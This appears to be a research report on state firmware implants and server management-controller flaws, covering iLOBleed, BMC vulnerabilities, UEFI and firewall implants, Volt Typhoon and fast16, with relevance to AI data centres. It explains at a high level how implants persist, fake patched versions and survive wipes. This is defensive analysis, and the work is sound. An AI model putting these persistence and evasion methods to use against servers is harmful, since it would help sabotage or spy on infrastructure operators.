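HPE said the attackers had exploited an old flaw. Its advisory, reproduced in BugZero (2022), says that the flaw affected only the fourth generation, iLO 4, and that HPE patched it in 2017. The patch was about three years old when the known attacks began. But HPE told TechTarget that it had fixed the vulnerabilities in 2018, possibly because it had more than one flaw in mind. Maher's *HP INTEGERATED LIGHTS OUT* (2021), a warning from Iran's national computer emergency team, lists one iLO flaw catalogued in 2017 and two from 2018.

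Installing the patch was necessary but did not guarantee safety. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a discussion on HPE's customer forum, someone from Amnpardaz wrote that the attacks had affected fully patched servers. Some had the newer iLO 5, although the company had found the implant only in iLO 4. If the implant was already there, it would show the patch as installed without installing it. On a clean iLO 4 server, an attacker could reinstall an older version that still had the flaw. iLO 5 had a setting to prevent such downgrades, but owners had to turn it on.

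HPE had told The Hacker News that customers who followed its earlier advice were not susceptible. That may be true of the original flaw, but it does not cover downgrades or servers that were already infected.

Amnpardaz did not name the attackers or the victims, and did not know how the attackers got in. They could have come through the network or from a server they already controlled. The company thought the cost of the operation pointed to a sophisticated group, probably backed by a government. SecurityWeek noted that people suspect the United States and Israel of other cyberattacks on Iran, but this is not evidence that either country made iLOBleed. The victims' location is also a weak clue, since an Iranian antivirus company would be most likely to find infections in Iran.

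The iLOBleed implant may have been used in a wave of attacks on Iran in July 2021. The Jerusalem Post reported that month that Padvish had detected more than 20 malicious files, some designed for firmware, after attacks on Iranian transport. Maher issued its iLO warning at about the same time and said that many recent attacks had come through victims' internal networks. The timing is consistent with a link, but neither source mentions iLOBleed, which Amnpardaz had not yet made public.

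### Why would a hidden implant wipe disks?

Amnpardaz thought the attackers had made "a blatant mistake". They had an implant that could carry out any command without being detected, and they used it for something its victims were bound to notice.

The attackers may instead have wiped the disks to destroy evidence of an earlier spying operation. Amnpardaz wrote that they had decided to wipe the disks and hide their tracks. This could explain the first wipe but not the later ones, because the evidence would already have been gone and each new failure would give the owner another reason to investigate.

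The repeated wiping makes more sense if the attackers wanted lasting disruption. After an ordinary wiper attack, the victim can rebuild the server and restore its data from a backup. iLOBleed could wipe the rebuilt server too, while its owner looked for the cause in the disks or the operating system. Stealth would have helped the sabotage by keeping the malware from being found and removed. Amnpardaz came close to this explanation when it said that the attackers "didn't think their malware will be found".

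The published evidence also does not rule out that the attackers used the implant for spying at first and later changed their plans. That evidence probably over-represents destructive cases, because Amnpardaz found the malware after the attackers had decided to wipe the disks, and an owner whose server still worked would have had little reason to inspect its BMC.

Sabotage seems the most likely explanation for how the attackers eventually used the iLOBleed implant, whatever its original purpose. Maersk could rebuild its computers after NotPetya because the wiper left nothing beneath their operating systems. If a saboteur put an implant like iLOBleed in an AI cluster, the operator would have to check every BMC before trusting the rebuilt servers.

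### New flaws in 2025 and 2026

On 25 June 2025, CISA added a flaw in AMI MegaRAC, a widely used firmware package for BMCs, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The flaw lets an attacker bypass the login and could give them complete control of a server (Goodin, 2025, *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*). It has the maximum severity score of 10.

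According to Moore, it was the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue. But HPE had acknowledged in 2021 that attackers were exploiting a flaw in its BMCs, and criminals had used BMCs to spread the JungleSec ransomware in 2018. The catalogue is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers target these controllers.

Later in 2025 the security company Binarly disclosed two flaws in how Supermicro's BMCs check new firmware. An attacker could alter a firmware file and the BMC would still accept it as correctly signed, as heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* explains. One flaw resulted from Supermicro's incomplete fix for an earlier problem. Supermicro had seen no attacks using either flaw. Binarly said the flaws affected large numbers of servers, including some in AI data centres, according to Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected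 with unremovable malware*.

The attacker would still need a way to install the altered file, normally an administrator's login. But the consequences are serious because the signature check is supposed to block malicious firmware even when someone has stolen such a login.

runZero's findings, which Moore presented in August 2026, cover many more manufacturers. His team confirmed 123 flaws in remote-management devices from 31 vendors, including HPE, Dell, Supermicro and the Chinese makers H3C and Huawei. It rated 23 of them critical or high. Some devices check passwords incorrectly, fail to enforce encryption during a session, or rely on secret keys that are identical in every unit. Most of the flaws are useful only to someone who already has a valid login.

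The most dangerous combinations of flaws let an attacker become an administrator without a password. Moore found four, affecting the software of three vendors. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) lists HPE, Supermicro and OpenBMC among the products with flaws in the login process, along with H3C and NVIDIA systems based on OpenBMC. OpenBMC is open-source software that several manufacturers adapt for their own controllers. runZero announced details of the flaws it found in OpenBMC on 15 September in a post by todb (2026), also called *Lights Out*.

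Moore found it harder to get from an administrator's account into the BMC's firmware, and harder still to get from there into the server's memory. That makes a lasting, hidden implant harder to install. But a saboteur who only wanted to switch servers off or erase them would not need an implant, because an administrator can already do both.

Moore's team relied heavily on AI models to find these flaws. The models examined firmware from 40 vendors and in one month processed 38 billion tokens, the small pieces of text they read and write. An intelligence service could run the same kind of search and keep the results secret.

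### How many controllers can attackers reach?

After Amnpardaz's report, the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure looked for vulnerable iLO systems on the public internet. It found them at 8,315 addresses on 1 January 2022 and began notifying the owners (Janssen, 2022, *Report DIVD-2021-00039*). By 15 February only 281 remained. Some owners may have updated their firmware, and others may have taken the BMC off the internet. The scan could not reach BMCs inside private networks. A controller infected with iLOBleed can also report a false version number, so a scan that relies on version numbers might count it as patched.

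Eclypsium counted 7,799 iLO controllers on the public internet, about 95% of which were iLO 3 or iLO 4. The login pages of 44 showed obvious signs of ransomware. Checking login pages would not reveal an implant designed to stay hidden.

Moore's scans in 2026 covered many more brands. One looked at the public internet and the other at devices inside company networks.

| What runZero counted | Public internet | Company networks |
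|---|---|---|
| Remote-management devices that answered, including decoys | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs among them | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Devices that give a scrambled password to anyone who asks | 23,288 | 61,817 |
| Devices open to attack without a password through older flaws | 2,481 | 10,776 |
| The same, including the new flaws | 28,785 | 38,119 |

The last two rows count devices that an attacker could probably take over, whether or not anyone has. The company figures come from networks that runZero had already mapped, so they may not be typical of all companies.

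The new flaws put 23% of the devices on the public internet at risk, compared with 29% inside companies. But about a fifth of the public devices are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Moore left them in the total. Without them, the public share would also be about 29%. The older flaws, though, are much more common inside companies, where they affect about 8% of devices, compared with 2% or 3% on the internet. Moore suspects survivor bias, since owners or attackers have probably already dealt with many of the easiest targets on the internet.

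In 2013, researchers identified a weakness in the standard that most BMCs follow. It requires a BMC to send a scrambled form of the password before the user has logged in, and an attacker can then try to work out the original without contacting the BMC again. Changing the settings does not remove the weakness, though a long random password makes it much less useful to an attacker. NVIDIA's security team has confirmed that the weakness remains.

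Moore's slides give the number of BMCs on the internet with this weakness as about 23,000 in one place and 24,000 in another. An independent scan on 6 May 2026 by a team called Lava found 24,650, according to BTW Media (2026). TechSpot's figure of as many as 75,000 is therefore probably too high. Lava also worked out the factory-format passwords of two modern Supermicro systems at an unnamed company that provides AI chips. The researchers did not log in, and said that the company later fixed the problem. At least one AI company had therefore left some of its BMCs open to the internet, but two machines are too few to judge how well AI companies protect theirs in general.

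### The disputed report about Supermicro

The most famous allegation about BMCs came in October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories to add tiny chips to Supermicro motherboards. According to the magazine, the chips could tamper with the BMC and give attackers access to the server, and the boards had reached almost 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon. The report relied on anonymous sources, including current and former US officials.

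Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story, and Apple's chief executive called on Bloomberg to retract it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. Supermicro hired an outside firm to test its boards and reported in December 2018 that the firm had found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer article in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

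Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. If Bloomberg was right about the number of companies affected, many people would have had the chance to find one and show it to independent researchers. The allegation is technically plausible, because a chip with access to the BMC could do what the article described, but without physical evidence it cannot count as an established case of sabotage or spying. A government might not need such a chip, because Binarly's findings suggest that altered firmware could have given an attacker similar control of some Supermicro servers without anyone tampering with the hardware at a factory.

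### Limiting the risk

The simplest precaution is to keep BMCs off the public internet. In 2023 the US government gave federal agencies 14 days to deal with exposed management interfaces. This precaution does not stop intruders who are already inside the organisation, as many were in the attacks Maher described. Hulshof's *DIVD-2021-00039* therefore recommends a completely separate network for iLO. Staff also have to make sure the BMC does not share the server's ordinary network port.

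A separate network does not stop an attacker who has taken over the server from reaching the BMC from there. According to Moore, some companies that rent out whole servers disable one of the internal connections between the server and the BMC, because a customer could use it to take over the BMC. Other owners could do the same, but might lose some convenient ways of managing their machines.

Hardware-verified firmware is a stronger defence against lasting implants. A chip, or a part of one that software cannot change, checks the BMC's firmware before it runs. Eclypsium says this would protect HPE servers from iLOBleed if their owners also prevent downgrades. The protection depends on the manufacturer getting every check right, which Supermicro failed to do in the software that approved its updates, so owners also need a way to inspect the firmware independently. They cannot rely on the version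 number a BMC displays. Amnpardaz released a free scanner for iLO in January 2022.

Old BMCs may be impossible to secure. The Amnpardaz employee knew of no way to protect HPE servers that could not block downgrades. Moore found factory passwords on 669 of the 7,816 iLO 4 controllers he tested, but on only one of 4,185 iLO 5 controllers. The real difference may be smaller, because he had fully searched only the weaker of two types of factory password. Getting rid of an old BMC usually means replacing the server, because the controller is part of the motherboard and HPE provides no way to switch it off completely.

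Most AI clusters use recent servers, so they avoid some of these older problems. But the flaws that Binarly and runZero found also affect current products, and server owners will have to keep installing BMC updates for as long as they use the machines.

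## Which state firmware implants survive disk wiping and reinstallation?

Attackers can leave code beneath the operating system in places other than the BMC. Investigators have found implants in motherboard boot firmware and hard disk firmware, and these survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. Implants in routers and firewalls vary more in what they survive. One persisted through the device vendor's security update but disappears when the device is unplugged. No public report shows a state delivering any of these implants through a corrupted vendor update.

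### Where code can outlast a disk wipe

Erasing a disk does not affect the firmware that sets up the hardware and starts the operating system, because that firmware is stored on a memory chip on the motherboard. In most modern computers and servers, this firmware follows a standard called UEFI. An implant in this firmware can copy its spyware into Windows every time the machine starts, even after the owner reinstalls Windows or replaces the disk.

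A disk has its own small computer, the controller, which carries out the operating system's requests to read and write data. The operating system can erase only the areas that the controller makes accessible. To inspect the controller's firmware, the operating system has to request a copy from that same firmware, so altered firmware can return a clean copy. Kaspersky therefore advised that throwing away a suspect drive is easier and cheaper than trying to clean it.

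Routers and firewalls usually get their whole operating system from the vendor as one file, called an image, which a small boot program loads. An implant in the image survives a restart, but installing a clean image removes it. An implant in the boot program can survive even a clean installation. Owners generally cannot run antivirus software on these devices.

### Disk firmware and the leaked NSA catalogue

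Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes a spying group, active since at least 2001, with a module that could rewrite hard disk firmware. The module gave the group hidden storage that survived formatting. Its newer version worked on 12 categories of drive, from makers including Seagate, Western Digital and Samsung. Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the group's malware in over 30 countries, including governments, telecommunications companies and nuclear researchers, but identified only a few that the group had targeted with the disk module.

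Kaspersky discovered the group by accident while studying different spyware on a computer in the Middle East. Its researchers noticed a module that was not part of that spyware. At least five other hacking groups had infected the same machine.

Kaspersky did not name a country, but many people suspected the NSA. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the NSA embed spyware in your computer?* reports that a Kaspersky researcher said the attackers must have had the drive makers' private source code. It is unknown whether the makers helped, and the EFF, an American digital-rights group, thought the evidence was too thin to conclude either way.

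There is better evidence that the NSA had tools of this general kind. In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published an internal NSA catalogue of implants, with entries dating mostly from 2008. One implant, DEITYBOUNCE, was stored in the boot firmware of Dell PowerEdge servers. IRONCHEF was for HP ProLiant servers and also used added hardware. Other implants were for hard disks and for Cisco, Juniper and Huawei network equipment. The catalogue lists what NSA staff could order but does not list victims, so it doesn't show how often they used the server implants.

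### Boot firmware on ordinary computers

ESET's *LoJax* (2018) was the first published report of a UEFI implant on a real victim's computer. ESET attributes the implant to Sednit, also known as APT28 and Fancy Bear, which US prosecutors identify as part of the GRU. The group copied its method from LoJack, an anti-theft product that is stored in a laptop's firmware so that a thief cannot remove it by reinstalling Windows. The targets were mostly government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe.

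ESET found altered copies of LoJack's small Windows program at several organisations, along with tools for reading and rewriting boot firmware. It then searched for the firmware implant with a new scanner in its antivirus product and found it on at least one computer. Most of the other infected machines probably had only the Windows program, which a reinstallation would have removed. ESET thought the group installed the implant only where it could, and at highly important organisations.

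Kaspersky found three more UEFI implants with its own firmware scanner. It reported one of them, MosaicRegressor, in October 2020. The spyware had infected the computers of several dozen diplomats and staff of non-governmental organisations in Africa, Asia and Europe, all with some connection to North Korea. Kaspersky found altered boot firmware on only two computers. One part of the spyware collected recently opened documents. Kaspersky thought the attackers spoke Chinese and, with low confidence, linked them to a known Chinese group.

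In January 2022 Kaspersky reported MoonBounce, a firmware implant it had found on one machine at an organisation that controlled several transport-technology companies. Kaspersky attributed the implant to APT41, the group suspected of the ASUS attack, and concluded that its purpose was long-term spying. MoonBounce changed an existing part of the boot firmware instead of adding a new one, and the malware it started ran only in memory, so examining the disk would have revealed nothing.

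CosmicStrand, which Kaspersky described in July 2022, infected ASUS and Gigabyte motherboards belonging to private individuals in China, Vietnam, Iran and Russia. Kaspersky did not say how many victims there were, could not connect them with any organisation, and did not establish what the attackers wanted. It thought the attackers spoke Chinese, which is not evidence that they worked for the Chinese state.

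### Altered routers and firewalls

In September 2015 Mandiant reported finding SYNful Knock, an altered operating-system image, on 14 Cisco routers in Ukraine, the Philippines, Mexico and India. The implant let the attackers log in with a secret password and load further tools. Its network traffic was distinctive, so other researchers could scan for it, and within days they found it at nearly 200 internet addresses. Mandiant suspected a state because of the skill involved but did not name one.

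A joint advisory by American and Japanese agencies in September 2023 described a similar practice by BlackTech, a group they linked to China. The group broke into the overseas branches of American and Japanese companies, replaced the firmware of branch routers with altered versions that hid its activity, and used the trusted connections between offices to reach headquarters. The agencies did not publish the number of victims.

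The most recent cases involve Cisco's ASA 5500-X firewalls. In 2025, government agencies investigating break-ins asked Cisco for help with infected devices. Cisco examined firmware from the devices and found the flaw the attackers had used. One implant, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre named RayInitiator, altered the program that starts the firewall and survived both restarts and software upgrades. The altered devices were older models whose hardware did not check that program.

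Cisco released corrected software in September 2025. In April 2026 the American and British governments disclosed another implant, FIRESTARTER, that could remain on a firewall after the update. The attackers had got in before the update, through two flaws that it fixed, and CISA (2026) warned that they could then return without using either flaw again. A firewall that had been updated promptly and showed the correct version number could therefore still be compromised.

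FIRESTARTER survived the update but would not have survived a proper wipe. Cisco Talos explains that when the firewall began an ordinary restart, the implant saved a copy of itself and set the system to run it at the next start. It had no time to do this if the power was cut suddenly, so Cisco says that pulling out the power cord removes the implant. Cisco still recommends reinstalling the whole system, because a sudden loss of power can corrupt the disk. Owners also have to replace the passwords, certificates and keys on any firewall known to have been infected.

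CISA found FIRESTARTER after noticing suspicious activity on one firewall during its continuous monitoring of a federal agency's network, according to Security Affairs' *CISA reports persistent FIRESTARTER backdoor on Cisco ASA device in federal network*. Cisco Talos attributes both sets of attacks to one state-sponsored spying group but does not name the state. *FIRESTARTER backdoor persists on Cisco firewalls after patching* (2026), a blog post by the security company Field Effect, associates the group with China.

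### How the implants arrived

| Implant | Reported | Suspected state | Known victims | How it probably arrived | What it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation disk firmware | 2015 | United States | A few | Malware already on the computer | Formatting and reinstallation |
| SYNful Knock | 2015 | None named | 14 routers, then nearly 200 addresses | Default or stolen administrator passwords | Restarts |
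| LoJax | 2018 | Russia | At least one computer | Malware already on the computer | Reinstallation and a new disk |
| MosaicRegressor | 2020 | China, with low confidence | Two computers | Unknown; perhaps physical access | Reinstallation and a new disk |
| MoonBounce | 2022 | China | One computer | Remote access to the computer | Reinstallation and a new disk |
| CosmicStrand | 2022 | None established | Unpublished number of individuals | Unknown; perhaps second-hand motherboards | Reinstallation and a new disk |
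| BlackTech's router firmware | 2023 | China | Unpublished | Administrator access to the router | Restarts |
| RayInitiator | 2025 | China, according to some companies | Unpublished | Flaws in the firewall's software | Restarts and upgrades |
| FIRESTARTER | 2026 | China, according to some companies | One federal firewall | The same flaws | Updates and ordinary restarts |

In seven of these nine cases, the attackers probably controlled the machine before they altered its firmware. The evidence is strongest for the Equation Group. Its disk module was an add-on to spyware that the group installed only after using a smaller program to confirm that the victim was of interest. At the federal agency, the attackers used another implant on the firewall before they added FIRESTARTER. For LoJax, ESET found the attackers' ordinary backdoors on most of the targeted systems and inferred that one of them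 had probably delivered the firmware tools. Kaspersky assumed that the attackers installed MoonBounce through remote access because it had found related malware elsewhere on the same network.

Physical access is more plausible in the two unexplained cases, though the evidence for it is inconclusive. The boot implant in MosaicRegressor was based on code leaked from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose instructions involved starting the target computer from a USB stick. Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company that described an early version of CosmicStrand in 2017, reported that one victim had bought a used motherboard online.

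States install implants by hand. According to the NSA catalogue, staff could install DEITYBOUNCE remotely or by intercepting a server on its way to the customer, and someone without technical training could do it with a USB stick. An NSA document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes agency staff opening intercepted shipments of network equipment, adding implants and sending the packages on. Interception is also a supply-chain compromise, but it affects one delivery at a time and does not tamper with the vendor's update channel.

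Kaspersky considered a corrupted update as a possible route for MosaicRegressor but had no evidence for it. It also reported no altered firmware in the ASUS attack. The known cases therefore suggest that states usually add firmware implants late in an operation, on machines they have already entered, to keep access they would otherwise lose.

These cases are weaker evidence that states never corrupt a vendor's firmware. ESET and Kaspersky found altered boot firmware by scanning for code that should not have been there. If attackers had corrupted a vendor's build system, every genuine copy of the firmware would contain the implant, so comparing a customer's machine with the vendor's official file would show no difference. Because so few victims are known, one undiscovered operation of that kind could also have reached more victims than all the known operations combined.

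Attackers might eventually prefer the vendor's channel because firmware differs between models. ESET found that the LoJax group had customised its tool for one firmware image. A spy interested in a few computers can manage that, but a saboteur who wanted to disable thousands of machines of several types would have to repeat the work for each type. The vendor already builds and tests a version for every model it supports.

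### What signed firmware, measured boot and attestation would catch

The usual defence is signed firmware, which a device accepts only if it carries the vendor's signature. The device can check the signature when an update is installed, each time it starts, or both. Secure Boot, a standard feature of UEFI computers, checks only the programs that the boot firmware loads, not the boot firmware itself. ESET concluded that Secure Boot would not have stopped LoJax, because LoJax was in the boot firmware.

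A check that begins in hardware, such as Intel's Boot Guard, available since 2013, can close this gap. ESET says that if the victim's computer had supported Boot Guard and the manufacturer had set it up correctly, the computer would not have started after the attackers altered its firmware. The same kind of check would probably have stopped RayInitiator, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found on firewalls that lacked such a check.

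Signature checks fail if attackers obtain the signing keys. In 2023 criminals stole and published data from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker. Binarly found that the data included Boot Guard keys for 116 products. Anyone with those keys could sign altered firmware that the affected machines would accept. The keys are difficult to replace because manufacturers permanently fix the information used to check signatures in the hardware.

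Genuine signed programs can also contain flaws. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, warned in *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) that attackers could use several such programs to run their own code before the operating system starts. Computers that trust the vendor's certificate will keep accepting those programs until their owners install an updated list of forbidden programs.

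Measured boot, by contrast, keeps a record and does not block anything. Each part of the start-up software calculates a fingerprint of the next part before running it. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if the code does, and it is sent to a security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). The chip combines each fingerprint with those it has already received, and software cannot reset the result without restarting the machine.

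In remote attestation, another computer requests that record. The TPM signs it with a key that stays inside the chip, and includes a random number from the other computer so that nobody can reuse an old response. The other computer then compares the record with the expected values. An organisation with thousands of servers could use this to find one whose boot firmware had changed, and keep it off the network until someone had examined it.

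Attestation would probably have exposed LoJax and the three UEFI implants Kaspersky found, if the first fingerprint came from code the attackers had not altered. Otherwise, the infected firmware could have sent the TPM the fingerprint of a clean version. Attestation would probably have missed the Equation Group's implant, because measured boot does not normally cover a disk's own firmware. Some newer servers can also request signed records from individual components, but this helps only if every important component supports it.

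A record made at start-up also captures little of what happens in memory later. FIRESTARTER, for example, deleted its start-up file once it was running in the memory of a legitimate program. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the only real way to detect it is to analyse the device's memory.

None of these defences would reliably catch a corrupted update from the vendor. The signature would be valid. The fingerprint would change, but it changes after every update, and the customer normally gets the new expected value from the vendor. If the vendor had unknowingly shipped an implant, that value would match the infected firmware. Customers could rarely check the firmware against its source code, because most vendors keep that code private. Once the implant was discovered, attestation could still show which machines had run the bad version. The version number displayed by an infected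 machine is not reliable evidence of this, as iLOBleed showed.

### One flaw in most servers' boot firmware

Boot firmware also varies less between vendors than the number of brands suggests. Much of it comes from EDK II, an open-source codebase maintained by the TianoCore project. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, says virtually all suppliers of UEFI firmware use EDK II extensively, including AMI, Insyde and Phoenix. Microsoft's version, Project Mu, contained the same vulnerable component.

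On 22 October 2026 TianoCore published details of a critical flaw in the EDK II code for network booting, which lets a machine load its operating system from another computer instead of its own disk. An attacker who can reach the machine over the network during a network boot can crash it and, in some circumstances, run code on it without a password. The flaw comes from a faulty calculation that dates from April 2008, according to The Hacker News (2026).

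Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with the help of its Gemini models, and an internal Anthropic model found it independently in September by reading the source code. The companies had planned to keep it secret until January, but AMI published a proposed fix in September that revealed the details. In a laboratory test, Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system on a machine with Secure Boot on.

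The flaw itself leaves nothing behind after a restart, but attackers could use it to install an implant that survives one. To do that, they would need to know exactly which firmware build the target was running, because the same code is arranged differently in each vendor's product. Without knowing the build, they could still stop the machine from starting. Crashing many brands of server would therefore take much less preparation than installing an implant on each.

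The French security company Quarkslab, which in 2024 described nine other flaws in the same part of EDK II, noted that network booting is popular in data centres and scientific computing clusters. Operators use it to set up or reinstall many servers at once. An attacker already inside such a network could wait for the operator to begin reinstalling machines, perhaps in response to an earlier attack.

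Before the fix reaches a server, TianoCore has to correct the shared code, firmware suppliers have to add the correction to their own versions, and server makers have to test it on each model. Owners then have to install the update. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that this could take months. At the start of December, server makers were still releasing their updates. Nobody had reported a real attack using the flaw, but code for exploiting it was already public, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026).

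The faulty code belonged to a package that had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023. The flaw was an ordinary programming mistake, and there is no sign that anyone planted it. It remained in the firmware of competing companies for 18 years, although anyone could read the source code. A state that deliberately slipped a similar flaw into EDK II could reach many vendors' products without breaking into any of them, and each vendor would sign the flawed firmware with its own key.

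## Does a discovered implant show spying or preparation for sabotage?

An implant that survives a disk wipe is as useful to a saboteur as to a spy. An intruder usually needs administrator rights to copy files from a server, and anyone with those rights can also delete the files. Most implants can download more programs, so the code that investigators recover may show only what the attacker has done so far.

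The SVR could have destroyed data through its Orion backdoor but, as far as investigators know, only spied. The GRU spied through M.E.Doc for weeks and then sent NotPetya to the same customers.

Attackers may sometimes not have decided in advance whether to use an implant for spying or sabotage, and their plans can change from either one to the other. In March 2026, just after the United States used cyberattacks to help open its war with Iran, former US cyber operators told Breaking Defense (2026) that they expected the mission to shift towards gathering intelligence.

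### Evidence of intent

A destructive payload (the part of malicious code that does the attacker's work) is the best evidence of planned sabotage, since a wiper has few uses other than destruction. A program that only copies documents is much weaker evidence that the attacker intends only to spy, because the attacker can add a wiper later.

The target can also indicate an implant's purpose. Any intelligence service would like to read a foreign ministry's email, but a water company's pump controls contain few secrets, so an implant there suggests preparation for sabotage. This reasoning can fail when attackers use a target of little intelligence value to reach a more valuable one, as the 3CX hackers did with the X_Trader download.

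An intruder's behaviour inside the network is stronger evidence of intent. Spies tend to search for documents and send them out, while saboteurs need to learn how the equipment works and how to reach it. But a careful spy also studies the network, and investigators often lack the records to tell what an intruder looked at.

The timing of the Viasat attack did much to reveal its purpose, since the modems failed on the morning Russia invaded Ukraine, but Viasat didn't have that evidence beforehand. If investigators can identify an attacker, they can check its record before an attack happens. The GRU unit behind NotPetya had already cut off electricity in Ukraine, so any access it gained deserved more alarm than similar access by a group known only for reading email.

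### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the United States and its closest intelligence allies attribute to the Chinese state. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned in a joint advisory about the group that it had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam. It had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies had high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services in a major crisis or war.

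The agencies had little malicious code to base that judgement on, because the group usually got in through flaws in firewalls and similar devices, stole administrators' passwords, and then worked with tools already on the victims' computers. The agencies relied instead on the group's choice of targets and its behaviour, which they considered "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage".

The intruders took little except login details, and they came back for new ones. At one organisation, they probably copied the main password database from three servers over four years. They also looked for routes to industrial control systems, the computers that operate physical equipment. In one confirmed case, they had reached one such system and could have reached another. CISA warned that such access could let them interfere with energy and water controls, or with the cooling of server rooms. An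 attacker might therefore be able to force a data centre to shut down without breaking into any of its servers.

Some of these targets do have intelligence value, since telephone companies hold records useful to spies and Guam has important American military bases. The case for sabotage is strongest where the group explored control systems and ignored the data. Even there, the agencies were forecasting what China would do in a crisis that has not happened.

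The United States does not describe every Chinese intrusion this way. In August 2025, US agencies and their foreign partners linked other intrusions into networks around the world to a "global espionage system" in *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. This distinction makes the Volt Typhoon assessment somewhat more credible, since the agencies evidently do not assume that every Chinese intrusion is preparation for sabotage.

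China denies responsibility, and its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center has repeatedly claimed that the United States fabricated Volt Typhoon to distract from its own hacking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran claims US exploited networking equipment backdoors during strikes*. But The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an indirect admission. If they were right, China may not have minded the United States knowing about the access, because a threat deters only if the other side knows about it.

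### Was SolarWinds acceptable espionage?

Investigators broadly agree that the SVR used Orion to spy. American officials and scholars disagreed about whether spying through a widely used software update was acceptable.

Senator Richard Durbin called the operation "virtually a declaration of war" in December 2020. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said that month that it was not "espionage as usual", because the attackers had recklessly endangered the software supply chain that everyone depends on. Anne Neuberger of the White House argued in February 2021 that a compromise this large was more than a single case of espionage, because the attackers could have used it for disruption.

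Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, thought such complaints showed a lack of self-awareness. He wrote that the United States had no principled basis for objecting because it also breaks into foreign government networks on a huge scale. The political scientists Erica Borghard and Jacquelyn Schneider also classed the operation as espionage, not cyberwar. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of international law, found it hard to show that Russia had broken international law, because it does not prohibit espionage as such.

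Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, and Ian Ward compared the SolarWinds hack with the hack of Microsoft Exchange email servers in early 2021, which the United States later blamed on China. They thought the Exchange hackers were more reckless because they left thousands of servers with backdoors that criminals could also use, while the SVR had concentrated on a small number of victims.

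Smith objects mainly to the collateral damage to the thousands of other Orion customers. A government could accept spying on its own agencies and still object to exposing so many bystanders. But this argument is awkward for the United States if it developed Flame with Israel, as The Washington Post reported in 2012, because Flame spread as a fake Microsoft update.

Neuberger's argument is about what the attackers could have done. That is a good reason for victims to take an intrusion seriously, but by the same standard almost every successful spying operation, including American ones, would count as a potential attack.

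### fast16, a tool for falsifying calculations

In a few cases the payload leaves little doubt that the implant was meant for sabotage. *fast16*, published by the American security company SentinelOne in April 2026, describes malicious code from 2005 that made engineering software produce wrong answers. The code altered chosen programs as the computer loaded them, then changed some of the numbers they calculated. SentinelOne found no way this part of the code would help steal data or gain access.

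The code also copied itself to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine would probably have got the same false result. SentinelOne points out that checking the work on a separate system would have exposed the tampering.

SentinelOne suggested three programs that the attackers might have been targeting but could not establish what fast16 was for. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed that one of these, LS-DYNA, was a target and identified another, AUTODYN. Engineers use both to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. Symantec found that fast16 interfered only with simulations of high explosives and concluded that its makers almost certainly wanted to sabotage nuclear weapons research.

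Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran* explains that the false results made the pressure in a simulated uranium core look too low. Engineers might then have concluded that a working design had failed. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told the site that the false results probably wasted time and resources and lowered morale. He highly doubts that the errors would have reached real equipment, whereas SentinelOne had thought they might contribute to catastrophic damage.

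Albright considers Iran the most likely target, though he cannot exclude North Korea or Syria. The makers are also unconfirmed. The name fast16 appears in a leaked NSA list of instructions for the agency's hackers on what to do if they came across other groups' tools. The entry reads "Nothing to see here – carry on". Zero Day takes this as a sign that the United States or an ally made fast16 and used it on real targets. The inference is reasonable, but no victim has come forward, and nobody has shown publicly that fast16 delayed a weapon.

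Sources also disagree about how it relates to Stuxnet. SentinelOne says it came at least five years before Stuxnet, apparently counting back from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Zero Day replies that Stuxnet was already in development in 2005 and reached Iran in 2007, so the two were probably parts of one campaign.

The makers of fast16 needed good intelligence about their target as well as programming skill. The code could handle up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its makers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers went back to the old version when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers then added support for it. If so, somebody was watching the engineers' work closely while fast16 was spoiling it. An investigator who had found only the surveillance tools would have called the operation espionage.

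In *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, the Chinese security company Antiy agrees with the American company SentinelOne that fast16 went beyond gathering intelligence, and calls it "a full-fledged military operation". The title suggests that Antiy also regards SentinelOne's disclosure as a display of power. This is one of the few cases in which American and Chinese companies agree on a tool's purpose.

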